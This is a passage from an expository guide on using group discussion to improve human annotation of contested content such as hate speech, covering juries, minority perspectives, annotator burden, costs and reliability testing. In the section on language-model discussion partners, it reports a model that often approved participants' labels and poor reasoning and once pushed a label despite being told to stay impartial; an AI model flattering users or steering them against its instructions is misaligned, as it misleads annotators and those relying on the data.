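Online juries, in which ordinary users decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, bring these problems into content moderation. In trials of such juries, participants considered the process fairer than existing moderation but disagreed about whether its verdicts should be binding or only advisory. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, 2022) used a survey that described a jury of six randomly selected Facebook users who received training, discussed the case by video and reached a unanimous decision. Surveys like this measure whether people would accept a verdict, but not whether another six users would have reached the same one.

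Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested juries' consistency by reconvening the same jury to judge a case similar to one it had already decided. Their system changed the pseudonyms that participants saw, so members didn't realise they had deliberated together before. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and colleagues had expected early remarks to send the two discussions in different directions.

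According to a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra, the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 online trials. Groups were consistent with their earlier decisions about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% when the researchers combined the votes of people who hadn't deliberated. If the verdicts had two options, voting without discussion was no more consistent than chance, which would produce a match half the time.

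That favours discussion, but the same people still reached a different verdict on more than a third of the similar cases. Some of those changes may have been justified, because similar cases aren't identical. Hu and colleagues also found that the consistency came partly from group polarization, with discussion hardening the initial majority opinion, so a jury can be consistent because it overrules the same minority each time.

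The experiment doesn't show whether separate juries agree. Their verdicts would also vary with who was selected. Suppose 60% of users find a comment hateful, nobody changes their mind, and each jury of five goes with its majority. A jury then says "hateful" 68% of the time, and two randomly selected juries agree only 57% of the time. If discussion merely confirms the initial majority, as some of Hu and colleagues' results suggest, it won't reduce this variation.

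Evidence from Weibo, the Chinese social media platform, confirms that the choice of committee members matters. *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation* studied a system that randomly assigned volunteers to committees, where they voted and commented on reported posts. Differences in members' leniency affected the votes enough that the researchers could use the random assignment to estimate the effect of a sanction. On average, sanctioned users posted far fewer offensive terms for a short time, but women sanctioned by the largely male committees showed no such effect.

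A requester can measure how much verdicts depend on the group by sending the same sample of items to two separately recruited groups. If the groups often reach opposite verdicts on a prescriptive task, the rule needs revision. On a descriptive task, a difference between groups may reflect the range of opinion, and more groups will describe that range better than longer discussions will.

### How recent annotation projects use discussion

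Several recent projects on harmful speech have used discussion mainly to improve their guidelines. They relied on small recruited teams instead of anonymous crowd workers and were not designed to measure how much the discussion helped.

Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, collected posts about online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Two annotators and an expert, all women, worked on each language. The annotators were native speakers who belonged to civil society organisations in the regions or worked for them as consultants. They applied labels defined by the researchers, then met to discuss disagreements after each of the first two batches.

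One disagreement was about men being insulted with slurs normally used against women. The guidelines didn't make clear whether this was gendered content. After discussion, the team decided that it was gendered but not gender-based violence, unless the slurs were so extreme that women reading them would probably be distressed. The annotators then relabelled earlier posts under the new rule. This is a good use of discussion in a prescriptive project because the annotators had found a case the guidelines didn't cover, and the answer applied to many posts.

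The final agreement scores don't show how much the discussions helped. On whether a post was gendered, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 in Arabic, 0.66 in French and 0.55 in Swahili, but only 567 of the 3,022 posts were in the batches the team discussed. From the second batch on, the selection method favoured posts on which a model was uncertain, so later posts may have been harder. Even if the requester had compared alpha before and after the meetings, a fall could have come from the harder posts rather than the new rules. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the latest label when annotators relabelled a post, which makes the data set coherent but hides what the discussions changed.

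*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Six volunteers independently labelled 500 examples of hate speech and recorded their reasons, then examined the disagreements together and wrote guidelines from what they learned. In the main phase, pairs of annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.915.

Their annotators had a different task, though, which was to sort hate speech into stereotypes, misinformation, conspiracy theories, dehumanizing language and non-factual claims. They could agree that a claim about immigrants is a stereotype without deciding whether a borderline comment is hateful, which is where values would matter most. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without any discussion. No comparison group labelled the remaining examples using guidelines a researcher had written alone, so it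 isn't clear what the joint examination added.

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes a study in which annotators of anti-autistic language helped redesign the task. They first worked alone with three techniques: choosing a score from a scale, answering questions that an algorithm converted into a score, and comparing sentences. In a later session, they worked together using the same techniques and simplified the labels. Redesigning the task lets annotators object to a category, which an ordinary discussion about one item doesn't. But they always worked alone first, so any improvement in the joint session could be due to practice.

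In a preliminary study, Rizvi also checked whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels, and took the results as a sign of how difficult the task was. This check takes little effort and works for any moral label. If annotators change 15% of their labels when they simply see the same sentences again, and 18% after a discussion, the discussion probably had little effect.

### Does consensus erase minority readings?

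Researchers who favour perspectivism, the practice of keeping several legitimate labels for an item, see a risk in asking groups to agree. Suppose four annotators read "Nothing personal, but I wouldn't want an immigrant teaching my kids" as a clumsy personal opinion. A fifth, an immigrant and a teacher, has heard the same words from parents who then tried to get her dismissed. If the group votes, she loses four to one but her label stays in the data, whereas if the group has to agree and she gives in, the final labels contain no record of her view.

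Fleisig and colleagues explain how researchers come to treat an annotator who disagrees with the group as a bad one. If they take the group average as the truth, any label far from it is statistically biased. They may then wrongly infer that the annotator is prejudiced, although she may know more about the comment than the others and the average may itself reflect prejudice. Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and gave different labels from graduate students. Such people are rare on general crowd platforms, so they will usually be in the minority.

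Critics also worry that discussions reward confident speakers, but the debates that Navajas and colleagues studied only partly support this. Confident people with moderate views had more influence, but confident people with extreme views made consensus less likely, which suggests that they resisted compromise. The views most likely to be lost may therefore be unusual ones that people hold with little confidence. If the teacher wonders whether she is being oversensitive, she may drop her objection even though she has a good reason for it.

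However, a vote records her label but not what she knows. In a discussion, she can explain what parents meant by the phrase, and the others may realise they judged it without that context. The others can also correct her if she has misread the comment. In the gender-based violence project, discussing the disagreement about slurs exposed an unclear rule that a majority vote would have hidden.

That example shows that discussion can reveal a misunderstanding, but not how often it does so or how many well-founded minority views are lost. The experiments on moral judgments and the jury study provide some evidence of social influence. They provide less evidence about misunderstandings, because researchers usually have no reference answer to tell them whether someone corrected a mistake or gave in to the group. It makes sense to let annotators exchange reasons without requiring them to agree. This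 keeps most of the benefit that supporters of discussion claim and removes the pressure to reach agreement, though not the pressure of knowing that everyone else disagrees.

A requester who keeps all the labels can no longer screen out careless annotators by checking who disagrees with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including some items so clear that reasonable disagreement is unlikely. An annotator who labels an explicit death threat harmless has probably stopped reading, which can't be assumed of one who takes the minority view of the comment about teachers.

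A requester can also train a model on individual annotators' labels. Davani and colleagues trained one to predict each annotator's label separately, then combined the predictions by majority vote. On seven tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions, it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The researchers scored the models against the majority label, so keeping individual labels need not make a model worse at predicting the majority's judgment, but whether the model represents minority views well remains untested by this comparison.

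The method also needs many labels from each person. In the hate-speech data, 18 annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. A crowd worker who joins one discussion and labels ten items provides too little data to model their judgment. In that case, the requester can store the separate labels as a distribution, together with the reasons.

### The burden on annotators from targeted groups

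Members of the group that a comment attacks may understand it best, but they also have to read attacks on themselves. In a discussion, they may also have to explain to strangers why an attack matters. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting the opinions of minorities can unduly burden them, especially if they gain little from the resulting system.

Random grouping can leave one annotator to speak for a whole minority. If immigrants make up 10% of annotators and the system forms groups of three, about 27% of groups will include an immigrant, and about 90% of those will include only one.

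Guaranteeing one immigrant per group would ensure that somebody can offer that perspective. But if groups have three members and immigrants are a tenth of the annotators, each immigrant would discuss 4.5 times as many comments as each other annotator. Putting two immigrants in every group, so that no immigrant is alone, would raise the ratio to 18. The requester would need to recruit more immigrants or hold fewer discussions.

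Zhang and colleagues avoided mixed groups by recruiting only women. Before the annotators started, a researcher in content moderation trained them to recognise trauma and look after their own well-being. The team also used software to select posts for labelling, partly so that annotators would label fewer posts and see less harmful content. They labelled about 16% of the 19,136 posts collected. Zhang and colleagues accept that an all-women team leaves out the perspectives of other people targeted by gender-based violence, such as LGBTQ+ people who aren't women.

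Delayed protocols could spare people some repetition. The teacher could explain once why the phrase worries her, and the requester could show her explanation to later groups, with her permission. This works only if the comments are similar enough. Nobody should have to keep answering objections to the explanation. Annotators should also be able to skip an item or leave a discussion without losing pay, since they can't always predict which comments will upset them.

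An annotator's explanation may identify her even under a pseudonym, especially if she mentions her school or her country of origin. The requester should ask about group membership during recruitment, where other annotators can't see the answers, and let people decide whether to mention it in the discussion. Before publishing any reasons, someone has to remove identifying details, which can be hard without losing the experience that made the reason useful. Zhang and colleagues excluded posts labelled as doxxing (publishing someone's private information) from their released data to protect survivors.

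## Estimating and reducing the cost

A requester pays for more than the minutes annotators spend discussing an item. Annotators also have to learn the rules, write their reasons, read other people's, and sometimes wait for a partner. Some leave before the end, and staff have to prepare the discussions and check the results.

Published prices are hard to compare because wages differed widely between studies. Drapeau and colleagues paid $0.05 a task, so a worker who labelled 20 sentences in the median time of 15 minutes earned about $4 an hour. Schaekermann and colleagues paid about $6 an hour in their 2018 group study, Chen and colleagues aimed for about $7 in their Cicero experiments, and Khadar and colleagues aimed for $15. It's safer to take the times from these studies and apply one wage to all of them.

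### Where the time goes

MicroTalk's arguments raised the median time for 20 sentences from 15 to 25 minutes, or from 45 to 75 seconds per sentence. Live debate takes much longer. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, workers took an average of 13.6 seconds to reconsider an answer after reading a stored counterargument, while a debate about the same sentences took 225.3 seconds. Debates about the word puzzles averaged 124 seconds.

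The paper calls the 225.3 seconds "worker time" but does not specify whether this is one participant's time or both participants' combined. Each participant earned $0.50 per debate, which is about $8 an hour if the figure is per person and about $16 if it is the combined total. The lower wage is closer to the $7 target, which suggests the figure is per person, but this is only weak evidence because the researchers set the pay from pilot runs. Debate times also varied a lot (the standard deviation was 234.8 seconds), so a requester should allow for some debates that last ten minutes.

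Workers spend part of that time waiting for their partner to reply. They also wait between debates, and the experiment added to the waiting because everyone had to finish labelling before the first chat. Outside an experiment, Cicero can give a waiting worker another item to label.

The 2018 study avoided paying workers to wait by fixing when each stage started. The four 15-minute stages began an hour apart, so workers did one hour of work over three and a quarter hours. They earned $6 and could do other things in the gaps. Paying for the gaps at the same rate would have raised their pay to $19.50.

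Training costs more when some people fail it. Cicero's $1 training bonus is roughly nine minutes' pay at about $7 an hour. Since 64% of the people recruited for debates passed, a requester who pays everyone for their time pays for about 13 minutes of training per worker kept. In the experiment, people who failed didn't get the bonus.

Dropout does more damage to groups than to individuals. In the 2018 study, 78.2% of workers finished all four stages, and 13.2% never came back after the first. Schaekermann and colleagues had to exclude 110 of their 418 groups (26%), and another 102 continued with only two people. Fewer than half kept all three members. A group was usable if the dissenter stayed and at least one of the other two did. If each person stays with probability *c*, independently of the others, the usable share is

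$$U = c\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big]$$

With *c* = 0.782, this gives 74.5%, close to the 73.7% observed. A requester who expects similar dropout would need to start about 136 groups to get 100 usable ones. The researchers tried to reduce dropout by emailing workers five minutes before each stage and reserving $2 of the $6 for those who completed all four. The emails warned that workers had only three minutes to join once a stage started, and this limit may have shut out some who were willing to continue.

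Staff time is easy to overlook. Khadar and colleagues needed six major versions of their language model's instructions before pilot tests went well. They also released the study to about 30 people at a time so they could check the work by hand.

### A budget for 1,000 items

Suppose a requester collects five independent labels for each of 1,000 items and sends the 100 most disputed items to discussion. The budget below uses these assumptions:

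- Everyone, including staff, earns $15 an hour. The budget leaves out platform fees and software.
- An independent label takes 45 seconds, as it did for workers who labelled sentences without MicroTalk's arguments.
- Fifty annotators do all the work. Training takes nine minutes and 64% of people pass, so the requester trains 78.
- Annotators split three to two on every disputed item, and nobody drops out.
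- Writing a reason takes 60 seconds. So does reading a summary and rating an item again in an anonymous round. Both times are guesses.
- For the single counterargument, one annotator on each side writes a reason, and all five read one and reconsider for 13.6 seconds. Staff check each reason for 15 seconds.
- For the debate, each of the two dissenters talks to a different member of the majority. All four spend 225.3 seconds debating and 60 seconds waiting, and staff supervise for five hours in total.
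- For the anonymous rounds, the independent labels count as round 1. All five annotators add a reason and then rate the item twice more. Staff spend three minutes on each of two summaries per item.

The independent labels cost $938 and training costs $176, whichever protocol the requester chooses. The discussions add the following:

| Cost for 100 disputed items | Single counterargument | Paired debate | Three anonymous rounds |
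|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' work per item | 188 seconds | 901 seconds | 900 seconds |
| Pay for that work | $78 | $376 | $375 |
| Pay for waiting | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Staff time | $13 | $75 | $150 |
| Total | $91 | $551 | $525 |
| Increase over labels and training | 8% | 49% | 47% |

The cost difference between debates and anonymous rounds is too small to mean much. If the 225.3 seconds covers both participants, the debates cost $363. If staff earn $40 an hour, the debates cost $676 and the anonymous rounds $775. The single counterargument remains far cheaper under either assumption.

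The debate budget also covers only revised labels. Groups that have to write a guideline take longer. Those in Chen and Zhang's study completed about ten items an hour, so each person spent about six minutes per item. At that speed, four participants would cost $6 per item, excluding waiting and staff time.

### Buying more labels instead

An independent label costs about 19 cents in this budget. The requester could buy about five more labels per disputed item for the price of a single counterargument, and 28 or 29 more for the price of a debate or the anonymous rounds.

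The extra labels help only if most annotators would get these items right. If annotators make errors independently and each is right 60% of the time, going from five labels to 33 raises the accuracy of a majority vote from 68% to about 88%. If each is right 45% of the time, the same increase lowers accuracy from 41% to about 28%. On Drapeau and colleagues' difficult sentences, the majority answer from independent votes stopped changing after three or four workers, and hiring more did not correct it.

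A requester can test whether more labels would help by collecting ten extra labels on each of 20 disputed items with reference answers, which costs less than $40. If the majority label moves towards the reference answers, more labels may be enough. Otherwise, the money is better spent on clearer guidelines or a discussion.

Chen and colleagues themselves advise against argumentation for many tasks. For ordinary training data, they think it may be better to spend the money on a larger number of noisy labels than on most forms of quality control, including majority voting. They would reserve argumentation for the hardest work, such as building a difficult test set or making a high-stakes decision that needs an explanation.

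Their figures also give a rough price per correction. Workers who debated held about one debate per sentence and gained 16.7 percentage points in accuracy, which comes to 22 minutes of debate, or $5.60, for each extra right answer. Workers who read stored counterarguments gained 6.8 points and spent about ten seconds per sentence reconsidering, which comes to 2.4 minutes, or $0.61. Each correction therefore cost about nine times as much with debate, though neither price includes the time spent writing the initial reasons.

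This suggests showing stored counterarguments first and holding debates only on the items that remain disputed. In the example budget, the first step costs $0.91 per item and each debate it avoids saves $4.76 in pay. This sequence is therefore cheaper than debating every item if counterarguments settle at least 19% of the items. No experiment has tested it, and a requester should check that the settled items have the right labels.

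### Adding labels only where annotators conflict

Collecting five labels for every item wastes money on the easy ones. *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (Sun, Kotek and colleagues, 2020) describes a strategy for resolving conflicts between annotators without discussion. It is designed to improve accuracy with little extra work while still collecting enough labels on ambiguous items. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used it to classify text for a commercial personal assistant. They report up to 20–30% less error than with other common labelling strategies, for example a fall from 10% to 7 or 8%.

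On yes/no items, the requester can also save labels by collecting them one at a time and stopping when either answer has three votes. The result is always the same as a majority vote among five, because the remaining votes could not change it. If 90% of annotators would give an item the same label, the requester needs 3.3 labels on average instead of five. Over 1,000 such items, that saves about $315, enough to debate 57 items at the budget's average price.

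However, stopping early hides some disagreement. A three-to-two split looks unanimous 10% of the time, when the three matching votes arrive first, and looks like three to one 30% of the time. A requester who uses votes to select items for discussion will therefore miss some. Stopping early also leaves less data for estimating how accurate each annotator is.

Sun and colleagues also show how to estimate accuracy without reference answers. The requester runs the same items through the same labelling process twice and calculates the share *Y* that get the same label both times. If wrong labels are spread evenly over many categories, the two runs will rarely produce the same wrong label, so accuracy is roughly the square root of *Y*. For example, if 81% of items get matching labels, the estimated accuracy is 90%.

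The method doesn't suit most tasks in this field. On a yes/no question, two wrong labels always match. With an accuracy of 70%, the runs would agree on 58% of items and the formula would put accuracy at 76%. The method also assumes that annotators have no systematic confusions. If they all infer from a woman's job in Lagos that she lives there, both runs will agree and the estimate will be too high. For 100 items, the paper gives a margin of error of ±0.015 for *Y*, but its own limit on the variance implies about ±0.22.

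### Letting annotators reply later

Chen and colleagues expect that Cicero would be much cheaper if partners replied at different times, since nobody would have to wait. They also expect less waiting per debate in a larger live project, where more people are online and more items need discussing, but they tested neither idea.

Delay can increase dropout, though. More than a fifth of the workers in the 2018 study left before its hourly stages ended, whereas only one worker left Cicero's debate condition after passing the training. The studies differed in other ways, but Schaekermann and colleagues also suggest starting discussions as soon as a disagreement appears, before workers leave the platform.

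A requester can reduce the risk from workers leaving by making each contribution useful even if its writer never returns. In MicroTalk, later workers can read an argument after its author has gone. In a delayed chat, a question such as "Where does the sentence say that?" doesn't help if nobody comes back to answer it, so it makes sense to ask each person for a complete reason first and leave questions for a later stage. A short summary can save newcomers from reading many contributions, but someone has to write and check it.

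### A language model as discussion partner

A language model is available whenever an annotator is ready to talk. Khadar and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and told it to follow the Socratic method, in which a person defends a claim against questions and revises it if the reasoning fails. They also told it to keep each reply to two or three sentences, though the replies still averaged 449 characters.

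Participants labelled one product review and one sentence, sent the model at least two messages about each, and could then change their labels. Everyone discussed both items, even if other annotators agreed with their labels.

On the sentences with reference answers, the number of correct labels rose from 38 to 46 out of 71. All of the net gain came from sentences that did not express the relation, where correct labels rose from 20 to 29 out of 45. On sentences that did express it, correct labels fell from 18 to 17 out of 26.

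The model seems to have done more than push people towards "not expressed", although such a push could also explain that pattern. Participants ended up with ten more "not expressed" labels than before. If the model had pushed them towards that label regardless of the sentences' content, about six of those ten would have been corrections and four would have been new mistakes. The net result was nine corrections and one mistake. Still, a few different answers could change this result, and the final accuracy of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

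The comparison with the 2018 group study is weaker, because Khadar and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to a model or a human group. They also had no group that reconsidered their labels alone. A fixed list of questions, such as "Which words support your label?" and "What would change your mind?", might produce some of the same gain without a model.

Participants were "very sure" of 57.5% of their labels before the chats and 85.3% afterwards. Khadar and colleagues count this increase in confidence as a benefit, but the chatbot's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and it sometimes approved poor reasoning. One participant reasoned that if the chatbot understood the label, other people would too. Confidence gained in this way is a poor reason to trust a label, especially when about a third of the final labels that had reference answers were wrong.

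The model saved waiting time but not necessarily working time. Participants averaged 7.7 minutes per item (15.4 minutes to label and discuss two items). Workers in the 2018 study averaged about six minutes per item (an hour for ten), although some were filler items that probably took less time than a discussion. Khadar and colleagues left time out of their comparison because they expected it always to favour their system. Their system did take less elapsed time, since their whole study took people about 20 minutes and the 2018 stages were spread over more than three hours, but it isn't clear that it took less paid time.

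In the example budget, subtracting 45 seconds for the first label leaves about seven minutes per annotator for the chat and revised label. If four annotators each discussed all 100 disputed items with a model, the discussions would cost $695, compared with $476 for human partners, including waiting time. The participants were new to the task and half their items were product reviews, so practised annotators working on single sentences would probably be faster. Even so, replacing the human partner with a model may not make discussion cheap.

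Sending only dissenters to the model would cost less, but it would give more work to people with minority views. If each chat takes seven minutes, someone who disagrees with the majority on 30 items does 3.5 hours of extra work, while someone who disagrees on ten does 70 minutes. With flat pay per item, the first person earns less per hour for disagreeing more often. Khadar and colleagues suggest paying for the extra time or giving every annotator the same chance of a discussion.

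### When one model talks to everyone

A model can repeat the same mistake to every annotator who labels an item, whereas human partners make different mistakes at least some of the time. In Khadar and colleagues' study, the model sometimes told participants that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly, although the guidelines allow some inferences. Some participants changed their labels as a result. In one chat, the model recommended "not expressed" despite its instructions to stay impartial. The researchers describe such failures as rare, and in most cases where a participant misunderstood something, the model corrected them.

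A discussion partner's rare mistakes do more harm when all the annotators share that partner. Suppose four of five annotators have the right label for each item, and each has a 40% chance of switching to the wrong one if their partner misunderstands the item. If every annotator has a different partner, and each partner independently misunderstands 5% of items, discussion produces a wrong majority on about 0.2% of items. If all five talk to one model that misunderstands 5% of items in every chat about them, the figure is 2.6%. The average number of wrong switches is the same in both cases, but the shared model is more likely to cause several on the same item, which can overturn the majority.

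Human partners also share some misreadings, so the real difference may be smaller. A more persuasive model would increase the difference, and the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment accepted a model's false answers about as often as its true ones.

Pushing all annotators in the same direction on a contested label can remove real differences of opinion without causing errors that a reference answer would reveal. For example, if five annotators discuss whether "You are an adult" is condescending, and a model repeatedly prompts them for explicit evidence of an insult, all five may end up calling the comment harmless. Khadar and colleagues warn that models tend to reflect majority views in their training data and may generate arguments against legitimate but unusual ones. They recommend using models alongside human discussion rather than replacing it entirely.

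Before using a model widely, a requester should test it on items with each possible reference answer and read the chats in which people changed a correct label. Giving the model the full guidelines may prevent some mistakes, and using two models for the same item makes it less likely that every annotator sees the same mistake. Two models can still share a bias, so some annotators should label the same items without talking to either.

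## Checking what the discussion changed and what to record

Suppose five annotators label a comment. Three give the right answer and two give the same wrong answer. Four of the ten possible pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 0.4, and accuracy is 0.6. During discussion, the two persuade the other three, so agreement rises to 1.0 and accuracy falls to 0. A requester who measured only agreement would count this as a perfect result.

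### Agreement among revised labels

Agreement is good evidence only when annotators reach it separately. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend testing reproducibility, meaning whether different people following the same instructions produce nearly the same data. They must therefore work independently, and others should be able to find similar people elsewhere. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that letting annotators discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus produces "deceptively higher" agreement, which no longer shows that others could replicate the data.

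High agreement after a discussion means only that those five people settled on the same label. Another five might have agreed on the other label. Requesters should therefore calculate alpha from the independent labels. To measure how reliable the protocol is, they can have several groups discuss the same items, treat each group as a single annotator and calculate alpha from the groups' results.

Discussion also affects the margin of error. Hayes and Krippendorff's software estimates it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the pairs of labels. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles, and alpha was 0.76 with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. After a discussion, one persuasive remark may make all ten pairs of labels in a group of five match, so sampling pairs would make the interval too narrow. Sampling whole groups instead of pairs accounts for this shared influence.

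Aggregation models that assume independent labels can badly underestimate the error rate of labels revised after discussion. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on a balanced yes/no task. If five independent labels match, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. Now suppose the annotators discuss every item and always adopt the label that most of them started with. All five labels then match on every item, but they are right only as often as a majority vote among five, which is 84% of the time, so the error rate is 16% rather than the 1.4% the formula gives.

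Expectation maximization would make this worse, because it would rate annotators who always agree as nearly perfect.

A requester can avoid this by running the model on the independent labels. If several separate groups discuss each item, the requester can instead enter each group's result as one label, so three groups of five count as three votes instead of fifteen. The requester shouldn't add a group's result to its members' independent labels, because that would count the same evidence twice.

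### A test with four conditions

A simple before-and-after comparison credits the discussion with everything that happened in between, including the benefit of a second look. To separate these effects, the requester can randomly assign annotators to four conditions:

| Condition | What happens before the revised label | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsider | Annotators work on other items, then label again | How much people change without new information |
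| See votes | They also see how others voted, but no reasons | The effect of knowing the votes, compared with reconsidering |
| Discuss | They see the votes and exchange reasons | The effect of the exchange, compared with seeing votes |
| Discuss separately | Other groups discuss the same items | How much the result depends on who took part |

The 2018 group study used the first three conditions and found no gain from reconsidering or seeing votes. In every condition, annotators should write a reason with their independent label and choose their final label from the same options, including "irresolvable" if the discussion groups have it.

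The test items should include some that the annotators already agree on, since discussion may overturn right answers as well as correct shared mistakes. Whoever sets the reference answers should do so before reading the discussions, because a persuasive argument could mislead them too.

Dropouts can raise accuracy in the same way as uncounted "irresolvable" answers, so the requester should decide in advance that if people leave, their independent labels will count as their final ones.

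### Counting the switches

The table below shows invented results for 20 items with five labels each, or 100 labels per condition. In every condition, 60 labels are initially correct.

| Condition | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Stayed wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsider | 5 | 4 | 56 | 35 | 61 |
| See votes | 9 | 7 | 53 | 31 | 62 |
| Discuss | 18 | 6 | 54 | 22 | 72 |

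Discussion corrected 18 of the 40 wrong labels (45%) and made 6 of the 60 right ones wrong (10%). Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, compared with one point for annotators who only reconsidered their labels and two for those who saw the votes without discussing them. Exchanging reasons therefore added about ten points. Seeing the votes raised the number of changed labels from nine to 16 but barely improved accuracy, which is consistent with conformity.

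The requester should also split the switches by reference answer. Suppose 50 labels are for toxic comments and 50 for harmless ones, with all 18 corrections on toxic comments and all six losses on harmless ones. Then all 24 switches went from "not toxic" to "toxic", and the discussion may simply have made people more likely to call any comment toxic. If 20 labels on toxic comments and 40 on harmless ones were right at the start, accuracy rose from 40% to 76% on toxic comments and fell from 80% to 68% on harmless ones. On a site where 90% of comments are harmless, these changes would lower overall accuracy from 76% to 69%.

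Annotators' accuracy can also rise without changing any item's final label. Suppose in nine of the 20 discussions, three annotators who are right persuade two who are wrong. In three others, three who are wrong persuade two who are right, and in the remaining eight nobody changes their label. This produces the same 18 corrections and six losses but leaves every item's majority label unchanged. Requesters who need one label per item would gain no accuracy, so they should report accuracy per item as well as per individual label.

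Counting each switch separately would overstate the evidence in this example. If the 24 switches were independent, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the switches happened in pairs, in 12 discussions, nine of which went the right way and three the wrong way. A split at least that uneven occurs by chance about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-to-one advantage, the requester would need about 30 discussions in which someone switches, or roughly 50 discussions overall at the rate seen here.

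### Tests without a reference answer

Krippendorff distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement with a trusted standard, from replicability across independent annotators and stability in one annotator over time. He ranks replicability as weaker evidence than accuracy but stronger than stability. Without a reference answer, nobody can measure accuracy, but a requester can still run other tests:

| Test | Encouraging result | Main weakness |
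|---|---|---|
| Separate groups discuss the same items | They reach the same result more often than separate majority votes do | All the groups may share a misreading |
| New annotators apply the guideline that came out of the discussion | They agree more than others do with the old guideline | People can apply a bad rule consistently |
| The same annotators label again after a delay | They keep their revised labels | They may just remember what they said |
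| Annotators say whether they accept the outcome | Those who disagreed with it also find it reasonable | People can accept a wrong outcome |

To measure whether discussion makes labels more repeatable, the match rate between discussion groups needs to be compared with the rate for groups that only vote. If 80% of annotators would call a comment toxic, two separate majority votes among five people match 89% of the time without any discussion, so a 90% match rate between discussion groups would barely improve on voting. The two groups also have to consist of different people, unlike the reconvened juries in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an argument that having independent subgroups discuss the same problem protects against groupthink. An item that one group settles and another leaves unresolved should count as a mismatch.

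To test a guideline, the requester should give new annotators only the written text and ask them to label items that nobody has discussed. A random half should use the old guideline instead. If the budget allows, another group can use a guideline that one researcher wrote alone, which would show whether the discussion was necessary. High agreement alone doesn't show that a guideline is good, since a rule like "mark every comment containing 'you' as toxic" would also produce nearly perfect agreement.

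In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), outside annotators relabelled part of the data from a written guide, without seeing the original labels or each other's decisions. The researchers report the annotators' agreement before adjudication, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, and don't count agreement within their own team as evidence of reliability. The outside annotators' consensus matched 78.9% of the original labels, which the researchers treat as a description, not an estimate of accuracy.

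For the delayed test, the requester can ask annotators to label the same items again two weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. If eight of the 24 people who switched in the example (33%) go back to their independent label, some of the persuasion was temporary. The requester should compare that 33% with the 9% of labels that changed in the reconsider condition, though the people who switched were probably less sure to begin with. Annotators who gave in to the group may also keep repeating its answer.

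Acceptance rates should be recorded separately for annotators who got the outcome they wanted and those who didn't. If all 80 annotators in the first group accept the outcome but only four of the 20 in the second do, the overall rate is 84%, while the rate in the second group is 20%. It also helps to ask those 20 annotators whether the group addressed their reasons, since people can find a decision fair and still think it wrong.

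A shared misreading like the one in the Lagos example can pass all four tests, so a requester with a written standard should have someone who knows the standard well check a sample, even if producing reference answers for every item is too expensive.

### What to store and publish

Researchers often leave out the details readers need to judge a discussion. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers released guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and described annotator training for 18.7%. They also often omitted adjudication, meaning how disagreements were settled. The figures are approximate because the model made some errors, and the search terms may have favoured papers that describe their annotation well.

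They recommend reporting, for every task, who the annotators were, how they were recruited and trained, how many labelled each item, what they earned and how the researchers controlled quality. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) offers a machine-readable form that records whether people or models did the labelling and whether they had instructions, rubrics and examples. These recommendations are for annotation in general. A requester who holds discussions should also keep a record like this for every annotator and item:

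| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent label and time | "Not toxic", 14:05 | Allows others to calculate reliability |
| Revised label and time | "Toxic", 15:40 | Shows who switched, and in which direction |
| Reasons and messages, in order | "'You are an adult' treats them like a child" | Shows which arguments came before a switch |
| What the annotator saw | Three votes and two reasons, no earlier message | Separates the effect of votes, reasons and context |
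| Annotator and group codes | Annotator 48, group 12 | Allows analysts to account for dependence |
| Status | Agreed, split, declared irresolvable or decided by the requester | Keeps rulings apart from agreement |
| Protocol and guideline versions | Protocol 1.2, guideline 3 | Separates labels collected under different rules |

The revised label needs its own entry even when it matches the independent one, because a blank field could mean either that the annotator kept their label or that they left before the end. If the requester changes a rule halfway through, they should add new labels without overwriting the old ones.

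*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, provides a simple way to record annotators' reasons. Two annotators label each text independently, then resolve routine disagreements by discussion and record their justification. If they disagree about a core concept, they consult the project lead or an expert, and the case goes into a file of difficult issues, which is a good source of material for the next version of the guidelines.

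Publishing only the final labels can hide most of the disagreement. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a data set of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, twelve annotators labelled whether passages were claims, premises or neither. They were unanimous on only about 30% of labels, and majority votes settled nearly all the rest. The researchers released every original annotation along with the final labels, so others can study the disagreements. The annotators voted without discussion, but the same policy suits a deliberated data set once someone has removed identifying details from the discussion messages.

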